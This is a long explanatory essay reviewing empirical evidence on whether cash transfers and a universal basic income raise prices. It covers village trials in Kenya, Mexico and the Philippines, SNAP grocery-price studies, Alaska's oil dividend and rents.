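Higher markups also attract competitors. In the Cournot example with four sellers, the payment raised the price from $12.00 to $12.40 and each seller's profit by 44%. If a fifth seller opens, the price falls back to $12.00, each seller earns what it did before the payment, and customers buy 25% more than they did before it. Cunha and colleagues expect this kind of competition to reduce price effects over time, but the price differences they measured between Mexican villages had not faded after as long as 22 months. During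 the American housing boom, house prices rose most in cities where building homes was hard. If anything, more grocery stores opened in those cities, but shop prices there still increased over the five years.

Over a longer period, higher demand can lower prices if sellers respond strongly enough. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2017) used barcode data from American shops between 2004 and 2013. Demand grew faster for the products that high-income households buy, and companies responded by introducing more of them, which increased competition. Prices rose 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly for households earning above $100,000 than for those earning below $30,000, which adds up to more than 6% over ten years. If a UBI permanently gave poorer people more to spend, companies might compete harder for their business too, but this would take years and couldn't happen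 where sellers can't expand.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) showed that most American supermarket and drugstore chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, in rich areas and poor ones. Such a chain would hardly react if one town received a UBI, but it might raise its prices if the whole country did. Daruich and Kozlowski (2023), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Uniform Pricing*, found that Argentine grocery chains operating in only one region adjusted their prices to local employment, while chains in several regions did not. In their model, prices respond half as much to a regional change as to a national one. If this held in the United States, the 1.5% to 2% increase in retail prices that Stroebel and Vavra measured when local house prices rose 10% would be 3% to 4% when house prices rose 10% everywhere.

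Local evidence could also miss price rises by manufacturers. Stroebel and Vavra found that wholesale prices were within 1% of the national average in 26 of the 32 markets they examined, so a boom in one city didn't raise the price its shops paid for cereal. Cunha and colleagues point out that the Mexican programme reached less than 1% of the country's households, too few to affect food manufacturers much. A UBI would reach every household, and cereal makers might raise their prices if their factories were already busy.

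Poorer areas may be the most exposed to price increases. Kim and Navarrete (2026), in *Lack of Uniform Prices or Lack of Uniform Retailers?*, found that poorer American metropolitan areas have fewer chains and less variety, and that large national retailers hold a bigger share of the market there. Cunha and colleagues make a similar point about high-poverty neighborhoods, where grocery stores are often few, food prices are often high, and a UBI would raise average incomes a lot. In the Cournot example, the same payment raised prices by 6.7% with one seller and 1.8% with nine.

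## Village experiments that measured prices after cash transfers

To measure whether cash transfers raise prices, researchers pay people in randomly chosen villages and compare prices there with prices in villages that received nothing. Comparing households within a village would miss a price rise, because those that received no money would pay the higher prices too. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Inflation*, reviewed studies of this kind from developing countries and found that most detected no price rise. These trials resemble a UBI more closely than the American housing boom does, because the extra money arrived as cash and went mostly to people who had little.

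### A thousand dollars per household in Kenya

Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, in rural western Kenya, paying by phone in three instalments over eight months. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment across 653 villages that used these payments. In the villages it selected, GiveDirectly paid every household that lived under a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty that applied to about a third of households. The money came to 75% of what a recipient household usually spent in a year, and to more than 15% of those villages' GDP during the 12 months when payments peaked.

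Villages in Siaya are close together and people shop in each other's markets, so money paid in one village could raise prices in the next. Egger and colleagues therefore divided the area into 68 clusters of villages and randomly assigned 33 to receive a lot of money and 35 to receive less. GiveDirectly then paid people in a randomly chosen two-thirds of the villages in the first set of clusters and one-third in the second. As a result, some markets had far more new cash around them than others purely by chance. Every month for at least two years, surveyors visited all 61 markets in and around the area and asked three sellers for the price of each of 70 products, including grain, fish, soap, nails and goats.

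Prices rose by an average of 0.1% over the payment period, with a margin of error that puts the upper limit at about 0.2%. In the month when the most money arrived near a market, prices there were about 0.4% higher, with an upper limit of 1%. No single product's price rose by more than 1.2%.

A household that usually spent $1,333 a year had $2,333 to spend after a $1,000 payment. A 0.1% rise in prices cost it about $2.30, so higher prices absorbed about 0.2% of the payment. Even at the upper limit for the average price rise, they would have absorbed 0.5%. Prices would have had to rise by 75% to cancel the payment.

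Households that received no payments had the most to lose from higher prices, but they also became better off. Eighteen months after the payments began, they were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as among recipients. They funded this with extra income, mostly from wages, rather than by borrowing, drawing down savings or receiving gifts from neighbors. Business revenue rose 65% in villages that received payments and 48% in the others, while profit fell as a share of revenue. Businesses in Siaya mostly sold more, whereas American grocery stores had widened their markups when local homeowners grew richer.

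Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar from GiveDirectly raised local output by $2.50 over 29 months, after adjusting for prices, a multiplier of 2.5. The estimate is imprecise, partly because they surveyed few households in the first months after a payment, when people probably spent the most. If the extra spending had only raised prices, the multiplier would have been zero. An estimate this high would turn up only about 3% of the time in that case, but 14% of the time if the true multiplier were 1. So the experiment is good evidence that output rose and weaker evidence that it rose by more than the payments.

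The clearest signs of scarcity were in wages and land. Among households that received nothing, hourly pay rose by an estimated 19 cents on a base of 70 cents, although that estimate is only borderline significant. Higher pay raises employers' costs, but it is also income for the workers. Villagers' estimates of land prices were 9% to 14% higher, which could be due to chance, and land rents showed no clear change.

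### How the shops met the extra demand

Businesses in Siaya sold much more without much new investment, new competitors or longer working hours. Egger and colleagues suggest that the businesses had spare capacity, though they call this speculative. The typical shop or workshop is run by its owner alone, and the average non-farm business serves 1.9 customers an hour. A mill owner who spends most of the day waiting for customers can grind twice as much grain without working longer days.

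Three of the same economists later worked with new colleagues to measure slack, surveying 5,380 businesses in Siaya and in four large markets in Nairobi, Kenya's capital (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024, *Slack and Economic Development*). The rural businesses said they were using 61% of their capacity on average, compared with about 80% for American manufacturers. In rural markets, 40% of businesses said they could produce 10% more at no extra cost, compared with 3% in Nairobi. Surveyors also watched some of the businesses for an hour and found that workers were busy less than half the time in the villages and 85% of the time in the Nairobi markets. But Nairobi businesses reported using 63% of their capacity, hardly more than the rural ones, so it isn't certain how much less slack the city has.

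Walker and colleagues attribute slack to people and machines coming in whole units. A village needs a whole mill even if it has only enough grain to run it for two hours a day, and a shopkeeper at the market has to stay there between customers. Extra demand fills the idle hours first, so prices barely move. Once those hours are full, the shopkeeper can serve more people only by hiring a second worker, and until that is worthwhile, raising prices is more profitable. The same extra spending could therefore raise prices much more in a busy town than in a quiet village.

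Walker and colleagues simulated the experiment in a model of Siaya's economy. Prices in the model rose 1.3%, compared with the 0.1% measured in the experiment. They argue that the experiment probably understated the rise because it compared markets with more new cash nearby to markets with less. Shoppers who move between markets spread price rises around the county, and the comparison can't detect an increase that every market shares. In the model, Egger and colleagues' method misses about 37% of the rise. This explains only part of the gap, because the method should still have detected a rise of about 0.7%, and the experiment measured only 0.4% even in the peak month. The 1.3% prediction assumes that sellers adjust their prices freely, but real sellers may adjust more slowly.

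The model is more useful for estimating what would have happened in a place with less slack. The last column below applies each price rise to the household with $1,333 of ordinary spending and a $1,000 payment, assuming its other income didn't change.

| Case | Price rise | Multiplier | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the experiment | 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Model of Siaya | 1.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
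| Model with cheap travel to the five largest markets | 3.4% | 1.3 | 8% |
| Model with no lumpy hiring, so little slack | 3.3% | 1.1 | 7% |
| The same, and workers can't leave farming | 7.7% | 1.0 | 17% |

In the main version of the model, shops and services can supply more because people leave farming to work in them, and the area buys more of its food from elsewhere. Payments four times as large would raise prices 6.2% if workers could move this way and 24% if they couldn't.

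In the last row of the table, higher prices offset about a sixth of the payment, but the area as a whole still gains a dollar of real income for each dollar it receives. The money came from donors outside the area, so local people could use it to buy goods from elsewhere. In the earlier example of five people with fixed output, the government created the money and the total gain was zero.

### GiveDirectly's connection to the research

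Paul Niehaus, who worked with Egger on the Kenyan study, co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president until 2017 and chaired its board when the results appeared. A finding that cash raises prices would have been awkward for the charity. He and his colleagues disclose the connection on the first page, and the study's design limited how much it could influence the results. They chose the villages by lottery, filed their analysis plans in advance and hired their own surveyors. Walker and colleagues, who do not include Niehaus, argued that the original price estimate was too low. The study won the Econometric Society's 2024 Frisch Medal for the best applied paper in its journal over four years, according to Oxford's Centre for the Study of African Economies (CSAE 2024). Researchers with no stake in the charity have also found small average effects, which is more reassuring than the prize.

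### Remote villages in Mexico

In the Mexican trial that Cunha and colleagues studied, the government randomly assigned about 200 poor villages to receive monthly boxes of food, cash of similar value, or nothing. About 89% of households in the villages qualified, so this programme was much closer to universal than the Kenyan one, although it paid only about $20 a month.

On average, cash caused no detectable rise in food prices. The food boxes lowered the prices of the foods inside them by almost 4%, because the government was trucking extra supplies into the village. But in the poorer, smaller and more remote half of the villages, where the payments added 10% to the village's income, cash raised food prices by 1.5%. If a family that lived on $200 a month received another $20 and everything it bought became 1.5% more expensive, its $220 would buy about as much as $216.75 did before. The payment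 would be worth $16.75, so higher prices would absorb 16% of it.

That is close to an upper limit for this estimate, because Cunha and colleagues measured only food prices. Jones and Marinescu's figures for the programme imply that food was a little over 60% of village spending, so if other prices didn't change, the share absorbed by higher prices falls to about 10%. Cunha and colleagues also warn that the estimate has wide margins of error. *Cash Transfers and Inflation* (Allen and Gentilini, 2025), a review for the International Food Policy Research Institute, points out that the price rises in different types of village were not statistically significant.

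Cunha and colleagues attribute the larger effects in remote villages to weaker links with the outside economy, which make local supply matter more, and to having few shops competing for customers. The median village had four stores, and store owners' accounts suggested weak competition. Some of what recipients lost to higher prices presumably went to neighbors who ran shops, and higher food prices helped households that grew food to sell. VoxDev, a website on development research, summarises a Kenyan study in which businesses facing little competition captured some of the cash by raising prices.

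The Kenyan evidence on remoteness is mixed. Egger and colleagues measured a price rise of 0.17% in the half of markets with fewer people living nearby and 0.07% in the other half. Walker and colleagues analysed the price data differently and found the largest rise, more than 1.5%, in the quarter of markets with the most people nearby. They suggest that competition explains why the Kenyan results differ from Mexico's, since the median Kenyan market had 82 businesses. Both patterns would fit the theory if prices rise wherever sellers struggle to expand, whether because supplies are hard to bring in or because the sellers are already busy. American cities have better roads and more shops than remote Mexican villages, but their businesses may well be busy, so prices could still rise there.

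### Eggs in the Philippines

The Philippine government's Pantawid programme pays poor families every month for years if they meet conditions such as sending their children to school. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) compared prices in villages with and without the programme. Rice and sugar cost the same in both. Eggs, which break easily, spoil and are hard to bring in from far away, cost 1.7% more in villages with the programme, a difference small enough to be chance. However, egg prices rose 6% to 8% in villages where nearly everyone received the payments, and World Bank (2019) reports increases of up to 25% in some heavily covered areas.

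The effect on a recipient's budget was small. Suppose a family living on $100 a month receives another $15 and spends $4 on eggs. A 7% rise in egg prices costs it 28 cents, or 2% of the payment, and a 25% rise costs it $1, or 7%. A family that just missed qualifying has the same extra cost but no payment. Filmer and colleagues found that stunting (being too short for one's age) rose by 11 percentage points among young children in families that didn't receive the money. A modest price rise caused this serious harm, which was still present two and a half years after the programme began. A UBI would pay those families too, which removes the main reason they were worse off.

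Eeshani Kandpal, one of the economists on the Philippine study, argues in the Center for Global Development's *When Does Cash Affect Prices?* that prices rise noticeably only when the extra demand is large and sellers can't easily expand. The payments covered 65% of households in the median Philippine village, whereas only a third of households qualified in Kenya. The amount of money doesn't explain the difference in price effects, since the payments added about 15% to local income in both places. Both studies tracked egg prices, but a main national highway runs through Siaya, whereas the Philippine villages with the largest effects were remote. World Bank researchers estimated that only about 4% of Philippine households live in places where such price rises are likely.

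Kandpal objects to the reassurance that cash raises the price of "only" perishable foods, because eggs, fish and vegetables are often the foods poor children need most. The Philippine villages where the largest share of households received cash are a better guide to a UBI than the average village.

### Other trials

The table gives the main results of the other trials in developing countries. The first three rows come from Jones and Marinescu, and the last two from Allen and Gentilini.

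| Country | Size of the payments | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico (Progresa, an earlier programme) | 19% of village food spending | None for 31 of 36 foods; small rises for five, including onions, lemons and eggs |
| Malawi | 3% of village spending | None for the five most common items |
| Lesotho, Malawi, Zambia (two programmes) and Zimbabwe | 17% to 27% of village spending | None for a standard basket of goods |
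| Liberia | At most 11% of local spending | No significant rise in a food price index |
| Malawi (a later trial) | At most 9% of local spending | No significant rise in a food price index |

The first Malawian programme was too small to reveal much. The five African programmes in the third row are more informative because the payments were large. Allen and Gentilini report that the researchers checked nine goods in each programme and found only one significant price change, when chance alone would produce about two. In Zimbabwe the researchers matched similar villages instead of choosing them at random. In Liberia and the later Malawian trial, prices appeared to rise somewhat more in the paid areas once the index included perishables such as chicken, eggs and tomatoes.

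These results agree with each other more than the public debate suggests, but they cover a narrow range of goods. Of the 12 studies in Allen and Gentilini's review, nearly all measured food prices. Egger and colleagues ran the only randomised trial that also tracked non-food goods, and the only trial to measure the price of a service looked at what Indonesian midwives charged for deliveries. None of the randomised trials tracked housing rents. A South African study that did cover housing found that welfare payments worth 3.5% of GDP had no significant effect on any category of prices, but it relied on official statistics rather than a randomised trial.

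The trial most like a UBI is also in Kenya, where GiveDirectly has promised some villages regular payments over many years. Economists have published short-term results, including a shift of work out of farming, but the trial isn't among the 12 studies that Allen and Gentilini found had tested for price changes, so it doesn't yet show whether higher prices would cancel out the payments.

A newer GiveDirectly trial in Chiradzulu, Malawi, may help answer it. GiveDirectly is giving every adult in randomly chosen villages about $550, or 70% to 100% of what an average household earned in a year. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, used data from before the payments to predict the results. They expect idle capacity to absorb the extra demand with little effect on prices. They predict a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.5, well below the Kenyan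 estimate.

They also propose a way to tell whether slack or trade keeps prices down. If local shops use their idle hours to meet the demand, local incomes should rise about as much as local spending. If traders bring in the goods from elsewhere, spending should rise much more than incomes. If trade is what keeps prices down, a larger programme such as a UBI, which would pay everyone, could still raise them because all the villages would draw on the same outside supply at once. If slack does, the main danger is paying any one village too much.

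### From villages to a rich country

Relative to the local economy, the Kenyan payments were about as large as a UBI of $1,000 a month would be in the United States, where it would cost more than 10% of GDP, based on Bourne's estimate. The money came from outside, and no local taxes offset it. A tax-financed UBI would add less to demand, so in this respect it would be less likely to raise prices than the village payments were. A UBI paid for with new money would be more likely to raise them, because it would bring in no extra goods from outside. *Cash transfers and prices*, a 2024 working paper from the South African Reserve Bank, makes the related criticism that trials leave out the price pressure that may follow when a government borrows to pay for a large programme.

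Trade explains less of the Kenyan result than one might expect. Egger and colleagues calculate that at least four-fifths of the extra spending went to local work and materials, so most of the extra supply came from Siaya's own shops and workshops. A rich country can import more goods if it runs a larger trade deficit, but its households spend a larger share of their money than Kenyan farmers do on housing, childcare and other things that can't be imported.

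The payments in Siaya also ended after eight months. Recipients knew this and still spent an estimated 93% of the money within 27 months, much of it on furniture, roofing and other durable goods. Kandpal argues that permanent payments push prices up more because the increase in demand lasts. Sellers would also have more reason to expand, though, if they expected demand to stay high. Price effects in the monthly programmes in Mexico and the Philippines persisted for about two years, which supports Kandpal's argument, but in both countries they were largest in places that are unusually hard to supply.

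The most serious difference is that American businesses have less idle capacity, or slack, than Kenyan ones. The model's estimates for an economy with little slack, where higher prices take 7% to 17% of the payment, are therefore probably a better guide than the measured 0.2%, though they still describe a poor farming county with a small housing market. Heavy job losses to AI would leave more Americans available to work, but they wouldn't add homes, and an unemployed accountant would need time to become a plumber or a nurse.

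None of the village trials show how a central bank would respond to a UBI. The payments in Siaya were less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so Kenya's central bank had no reason to react. If a national UBI began to push up prices, the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates. That would limit the price increases but put some people out of work, which the absorbed share doesn't measure.

Based on the village trials, Jones and Marinescu expected universal payments to have small effects on prices in rich countries too. They noted that rich countries differ in two main ways, with better access to world supply, which should limit price increases, but less idle capacity, which should make them larger. They turned to Alaska, the only American state that pays all its residents every year.

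## Consumer prices in the United States: food benefits and Alaska's dividend

Alaska's dividend is the closest thing to a UBI in the United States, but economists have learned more about American prices from food benefits, which reach far more people and have risen by different amounts in different states. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, paid 42 million people $94 billion in 2024, or about $187 a month each, according to *Welfare Implications of Increased Retailer Participation in SNAP* (Byrne, Dong and colleagues, 2025). People with low incomes receive the money on a payment card that works only for groceries in approved shops, so they can't spend it on rent, hot meals or alcohol.

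If sellers can capture a payment by raising prices, grocers should find it easy to capture food benefits, because recipients have to spend them on food.

### Prices in the week the benefits arrive

In Nevada, every recipient gets the month's food benefits on the first. Hastings and Washington (2010), in *The First of the Month Effect*, studied checkout records from a supermarket chain there. According to Jones and Marinescu's review, shoppers bought 32% more in the week the benefits arrived, and prices were 3% higher. A family that spent all its benefits that week could have bought about 3% less than if it had spent them later in the month. In a 2008 working paper, Hastings and Washington called the price increase small compared with the change in demand and concluded that most of the benefit reached the people it was meant for.

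Their data came from three stores in one state, and other things also happen at the start of a month, such as paychecks and rent payments. Goldin, Homonoff and Meckel (2021), in *Issuance and Incidence*, avoided both problems by using data from 11,508 grocery stores across the country between 2006 and 2014. Some states pay everyone on one day, while Missouri spreads its payments over the first 22 days of the month, and 12 states changed their schedules during the period. These differences let them separate the effect of the benefits from that of other start-of-month events.

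They found that food sales were 5.6% higher in a week when a state paid out all its benefits than in a week when it paid none. In neighborhoods where more than a fifth of households received SNAP, sales were 19% higher. Yet prices hardly moved. The estimates rule out an average change of more than 0.1%, or 0.2% in the neighborhoods with many recipients. The Nevada result probably reflects how one chain set its prices. However, an early version of that study included four more stores in states with staggered payments, where prices fell later in the month, as expected if benefits were driving them.

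Goldin and colleagues also looked at why stores didn't charge more when they were busy. Customers in the benefit weeks were about 1% more sensitive to prices than those in other weeks, presumably because more of them were poor, so a profit-maximizing store would have had reason to cut its prices by 0.1% to 0.8%. Some managers may also not bother to change prices from week to week.

Stores could still be charging more all month because their customers receive benefits all year. A UBI would raise demand permanently, so the effect of a lasting increase in benefits matters more.

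### Grocery prices after a lasting increase

Congress raised the maximum SNAP benefit by about 8.5% in October 2008 and by 13.6% in April 2009. Leung and Seo (2023), in *How do government transfer payments affect retail prices and welfare?*, found that a 1% increase in benefits per resident raised grocery prices by 0.08%, and that the price increase lasted.

Recessions push more people onto SNAP and also hold prices down, so a simple comparison understates how much benefits raise prices. Leung and Seo avoided this problem by using a quirk in the benefit formula. Households with higher utility bills receive more, but each state estimates those bills using its own method, which in most cases it had chosen decades earlier. In October 2008 New Hampshire raised its estimate by 29% and Wyoming cut its estimate by 23%, although temperatures in the two states had followed nearly the same path. Recipients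 in New Hampshire ended up with $10 a month more. Leung and Seo calculated how much each state's 2006 recipients would have gained from rule changes alone, and used those amounts to compare grocery prices across states. The estimated effect on prices was about four times as large as in the simple comparison. The recession's effect on prices may be why another study of the 2009 increase, which Jones and Marinescu describe, found slightly lower prices in places with many recipients.

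Each of the two increases raised average benefits by about 15%, which raised grocery prices by about 1.2%. Prices rose more in counties with more recipients and in counties where a few grocers dominated the market. They also rose for products that SNAP doesn't cover. Drugstores and big general retailers showed no clear response, as expected of chains that charge the same prices nationwide.

Jones and Marinescu's review, citing a 2018 draft, gives Leung and Seo's result as 0.8%, ten times the published figure. In a later draft, included in the dissertation *The Impact of Government Policies on Retail Prices and Welfare*, Leung (2019) calculated that benefits would have to rise about 10% to make up for higher prices. The published article puts this at 7%. These figures are too close for the estimate to have fallen tenfold between drafts, so the 0.8% is probably a misplaced decimal point.

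The 7% is an absorbed share, meaning the part of a benefit increase that a family loses to higher prices. Suppose a family receives $500 a month in benefits and the government raises benefits by 1%, which gives the family $5 more. The price of the food that SNAP covers rises about 0.07%, so the family's $500 of groceries costs 36 cents more, or 7% of the extra $5. If the family also spends $200 of its own money on groceries, it loses 51 cents, or 10%. Given the margin of error on the price estimate, the 7% could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

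People using SNAP lose little mainly because other shoppers share the cost. In Leung and Seo's calculation, SNAP paid for about 17% of groceries, so a 1% increase in benefits is worth about 0.17% of grocery sales. The 0.07% price rise applies to everyone's groceries, so shoppers as a group pay about 43 cents more for each extra dollar of benefits. People using SNAP pay 7 cents of that, and everyone else pays 36 cents, or about 5 cents per person. If the whole population received the same food benefit, nobody else would share the cost, and by this arithmetic the average person would lose about 43% of the benefit.

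The Foundation for Government Accountability, which campaigns for smaller welfare programmes, argued that the near-tripling of SNAP spending during the pandemic had raised grocery prices by more than 15%, according to TheBlaze's *Biden's unlawful food stamp expansion is driving massive spikes in grocery prices*. The foundation extrapolated in a straight line from Leung and Seo's result, which amounts to 1% higher prices for every 12.5% increase in benefits. But Leung and Seo estimated an elasticity, which compounds, so a tripling implies a rise of about 9%. Even that figure applies a result from benefit increases of about 15% to one more than ten times as large. The emergency payments have since ended. RTI International reports that the maximum benefit rose permanently by 21% in October 2021, which would imply a price rise of about 1.5% if total benefits grew in proportion.

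### When higher demand brings more sellers

Economic theory suggests that extra demand can also attract competitors over several years. *What is the Impact of Food Stamps on Prices and Products Variety?* (Jaravel, 2017) looked for this effect among poorer shoppers. Between 2001 and 2007, many states made it easier to sign up for food stamps and stay on them. The share of eligible people who received them rose by about 11 percentage points on average, but by much more in some states than in others.

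Jaravel compared the prices paid by households poor enough to qualify with those paid by other households in the same state. On foods with strong local brands, a 10-point rise in sign-ups lowered poorer households' inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year relative to other households. It also brought them a greater variety of food products. There was no clear effect on non-food products or on foods dominated by national brands, as one would expect if local demand for food was the cause. Across all products, the effect was only 0.08 points a year and could be due to chance.

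This seems to contradict Leung and Seo, but they followed prices for months after a benefit increase, while Jaravel measured average inflation over four years, which gave sellers time to introduce products. Jaravel's method would also miss any price rise that affected all of a state's shoppers equally. Leung and Seo found a nearly equal rise, with prices responding only slightly more for the poorest quarter of households than for the richest. So poorer households may have done better than their neighbors even though both paid more.

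Jaravel's data on retailers' margins avoid this problem because they don't depend on comparing households. In the 20 states with data, the gap between what stores paid for a product and what they charged averaged 44% of the price, and a 10-point rise in sign-ups reduced it by about 0.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that competition increased, although it comes from only one dataset of retailers' costs and gives little information about manufacturers' prices.

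Higher benefits also drew existing stores into the programme. To accept SNAP, a store must stock a range of basic foods and install the payment system, and a dollar store might need new refrigerators. Byrne and colleagues report that the number of participating stores rose 67% between 2007 and 2012, mostly because dollar stores, drugstores, convenience stores and other non-traditional food sellers joined. Stores that joined sold 6% more food and offered 4% more products. Their prices rose by at most 0.6%, if at all, and nearby competitors lost a few sales without changing their prices. However, nine national chains made most of the decisions to join, and such chains tend not to adjust prices to local demand anyway.

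These results suggest that competition may eventually reverse some of the price increase, but Leung and Seo's estimate is the better guide to the first year or two of a larger payment. It also supports the sceptics most strongly.

### Why cash would affect grocery prices less

Leung and Seo cite research in which households spent 50 to 60 cents of each extra dollar of food benefits on groceries, but no more than 10 cents of an extra dollar of cash. Economists call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands. In theory, most recipients should treat food benefits like cash, because they already spend more on groceries than they receive in benefits. A family that gets $500 in benefits and spends $700 on groceries could respond to an extra $50 in benefits by using $50 less of its own money on food and spending it on something else.

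Food benefits therefore concentrate demand on a single kind of shop, selling goods that people don't cut back on much when prices rise. Leung and Seo calculate that if recipients had treated SNAP like cash, a 1% increase in benefits would have raised grocery prices by about 0.02% instead of 0.07%. Shoppers as a group would then pay about 12 cents more for groceries for each extra dollar of benefits, instead of 43 cents. They think this difference between food benefits and cash helps explain why prices rose so little in the Kenyan experiment, where people spread cash over many kinds of goods.

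A reasonable rough estimate is that the average person would lose 12 cents per dollar of a UBI to higher supermarket prices if taxes didn't reduce demand elsewhere. But 90 cents of each dollar would go to savings and other markets, and we can't infer from food prices what landlords or childcare centers would charge.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska pays cash that people can spend on anything. The state invests some of its oil revenue through the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982, everyone who has lived in Alaska for at least a year, including children, has received a yearly share of the returns. The payment has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015. Altogether, Alaskans receive about $7.25 in dividends for every $100 they earn from work. No tax on residents offsets the dividend, because the money comes from oil and investments.

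Estimating the dividend's effect on prices requires knowing how prices would have changed without it. No single state is enough like Alaska to serve as a comparison, so Jones and Marinescu used the synthetic control method, which builds one out of several states. They started with the states that had continuous price records from 1978, covering about 70% of consumer spending. They then weighted the states so that their average resembled Alaska before 1982 in inflation, age, education and types of work. For overall inflation, the best "synthetic Alaska" was 56% Minnesota, 35% Maryland and 9% Colorado. Any gap between the real Alaska and the synthetic one after 1982 is the estimated effect of the dividend.

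A gap could also open by chance, so Jones and Marinescu repeated the procedure about 780 times, pretending that another state had started a dividend or that Alaska had started its own in a different year. For overall inflation, 44% of these tests produced a gap as large as the real one, so the real gap is weak evidence that the dividend affected inflation.

The table shows the estimated effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Tradable goods, such as clothes, can come from other states, unlike non-tradable ones, such as haircuts. The first method matched Alaska's average inflation or prices before 1982, along with its population and industries. The second matched only inflation or prices, but in each separate year.

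| Measure | All | Non-tradable | Tradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly inflation, 1982–2015, in percentage points (first method) | 0.20 (−0.49 to 0.98) | 0.03 (−1.09 to 1.05) | 0.35 (−0.45 to 1.39) |
| The same (second method) | 0.41 (−0.22 to 1.12) | 0.12 (−0.92 to 0.96) | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.34) |
| Price level, 1982–86, in points where 1981 = 100 (first method) | 4.5 (0.4 to 8.9) | 3.3 (−2.1 to 8.8) | 5.7 (0.3 to 11.1) |
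| The same (second method) | 6.3 (1.8 to 10.5) | 1.0 (−4.6 to 6.8) | 3.0 (−2.5 to 8.8) |

All the estimates are above zero, which fits the objection to a UBI, but the intervals are very wide. An extra 0.2 points of inflation a year would raise prices about 7% over 34 years, enough to cancel nearly all of the dividend for a typical worker whose pay didn't rise. The ends of the interval correspond to prices 15% lower and 39% higher, so the results are consistent with the dividend either lowering prices or leaving most Alaskans much worse off.

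Three of the price-level estimates are clearly above zero, which is some evidence that the dividend raised prices, but there are good reasons to doubt them. American inflation was changing quickly around 1982, and the synthetic Alaska followed the real one badly even before the dividend began. For overall inflation, it missed by about 2.8 percentage points in a typical year, a worse fit than in 97% of the false starts. The second method cut the miss to 0.7 points, but that was still a worse fit than in 91% of the false starts. Alaska also depended on oil more than any other state in the data, although Jones and Marinescu found that accounting for oil didn't change their results much.

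The estimates are also larger for tradable than for non-tradable goods in every row, although extra local spending should mostly raise non-tradable prices. The intervals overlap, so this could be chance, but it suggests that something other than the dividend was pushing prices up. The early payments also seem too small to explain a 4.5% rise in prices. Even if each dollar of the $331 dividend in 1984 had added a dollar to total spending, and shops had sold no more goods, a rise that large would have required an average income of about $7,400 a year, and incomes in Alaska were well above that.

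Jones and Marinescu conclude that the evidence from Alaska gives little reason to change the view they formed from the village trials. It gives sceptics equally little reason to change their view.

### Whether Alaska's inflation fell because of the dividend

Supporters of a UBI often say that Alaska has already proved that higher prices would not cancel it out. In *Alaska vs. the U.S. Before and After Existence of the Yearly Alaskan Dividend*, Santens compares Alaska's consumer price index with the national one. Alaska's was higher in 1981 (92.4 against 90.9) and 1982 (97.4 against 96.5). In 1983, the first full year with a dividend, it was lower (99.2 against 99.6), and Santens writes that it has stayed lower since. He concludes from this that a dollar began to buy more in Alaska than elsewhere, and that the dividend "did not cause any inflation".

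A price index tracks how prices change within an area, so it can't show where a dollar buys more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets each area's index to average 100 over 1982 to 1984, so an index of 99 in two places means that prices in both are about 1% below their own average for those years. Santens himself points out that Alaska is more expensive to live in. The choice of those years also explains why the lines cross when they do. Because both indexes must average 100 over that period, a place where prices rise more slowly than in the country as a whole will have a higher index before 1982 and a lower one after 1984. The lines would have crossed at about the same time even if Alaska had never paid a dividend.

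The indexes do show that inflation in 1982 was lower in Alaska (5.4%) than nationally (6.2%). But the first dividend didn't arrive until October of that year, so it can hardly explain most of the difference. Below-average inflation also doesn't prove that the dividend had no effect, because Alaska's inflation might have been lower still without it. After 1982, prices were higher in the real Alaska than in the synthetic one. Santens acknowledges that other factors could explain the change, so it is hard to see how he can be certain that the dividend caused no inflation.

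### Signs of extra local demand

Employment gives some indication of whether the dividend increased local spending and whether businesses kept up with it. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) used the same method and found that the dividend had no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. People who receive extra income might be expected to work a little less, but Jones and Marinescu suggest that extra spending offset this by leading local businesses to hire. Employment responded more positively in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, which fits this explanation.

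This is consistent with the dividend raising output as well as demand, which would limit any price increase. But the evidence is indirect and comes from a payment far smaller than a UBI. Even the 2015 dividend of $2,072 was only about a sixth of what $1,000 a month would provide in a year. A restaurant that can hire enough part-time cooks to meet the extra demand from the dividend might not be able to hire enough for a payment six times as large.

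## Rents when tenants receive more money

The claim that sellers would capture a UBI is most plausible for housing, because cities can't add homes quickly when tenants have more to spend, and tenants struggle to cut back. Land is fixed, a block of flats takes years to plan and build, and traders can't bring in homes from another state as they do grain. A family can give up restaurant meals but has to live somewhere. But none of the randomised village trials measured rents.

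Rents rise less when builders have longer to respond. In the formula for a competitive market, a 6% increase in demand raised the price 12% when supply was fixed and 3% when the supply elasticity was 1.5. In one city, rents might be 12% higher in the first year of a UBI than without it, and 3% higher in the tenth. Even in the first year, supply isn't completely fixed, since owners can let spare rooms and holiday flats, and cities that have lost population have empty homes.

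Over ten years, the effect on rents depends heavily on local building rules. If a city allows only detached houses on most of its land, or takes years to approve a block of flats, high rents can't attract much construction. Where the rules allow it, higher rents make new buildings profitable, and the added housing holds rents down. *Supply Shock Versus Demand Shock* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2020) found that large new apartment buildings in low-income areas lowered nearby rents by 5% to 7%, compared with rents slightly farther away or near sites developed later. A national UBI might therefore raise rents permanently in San Francisco, where building is hard, but only for a few years in Houston, where it is easier.

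### Who gains from rent subsidies

Many governments pay part of poor tenants' rent, and economists have used changes in these subsidies to measure how much of the money goes to landlords through higher rents. Their estimates range from most of it to almost none.

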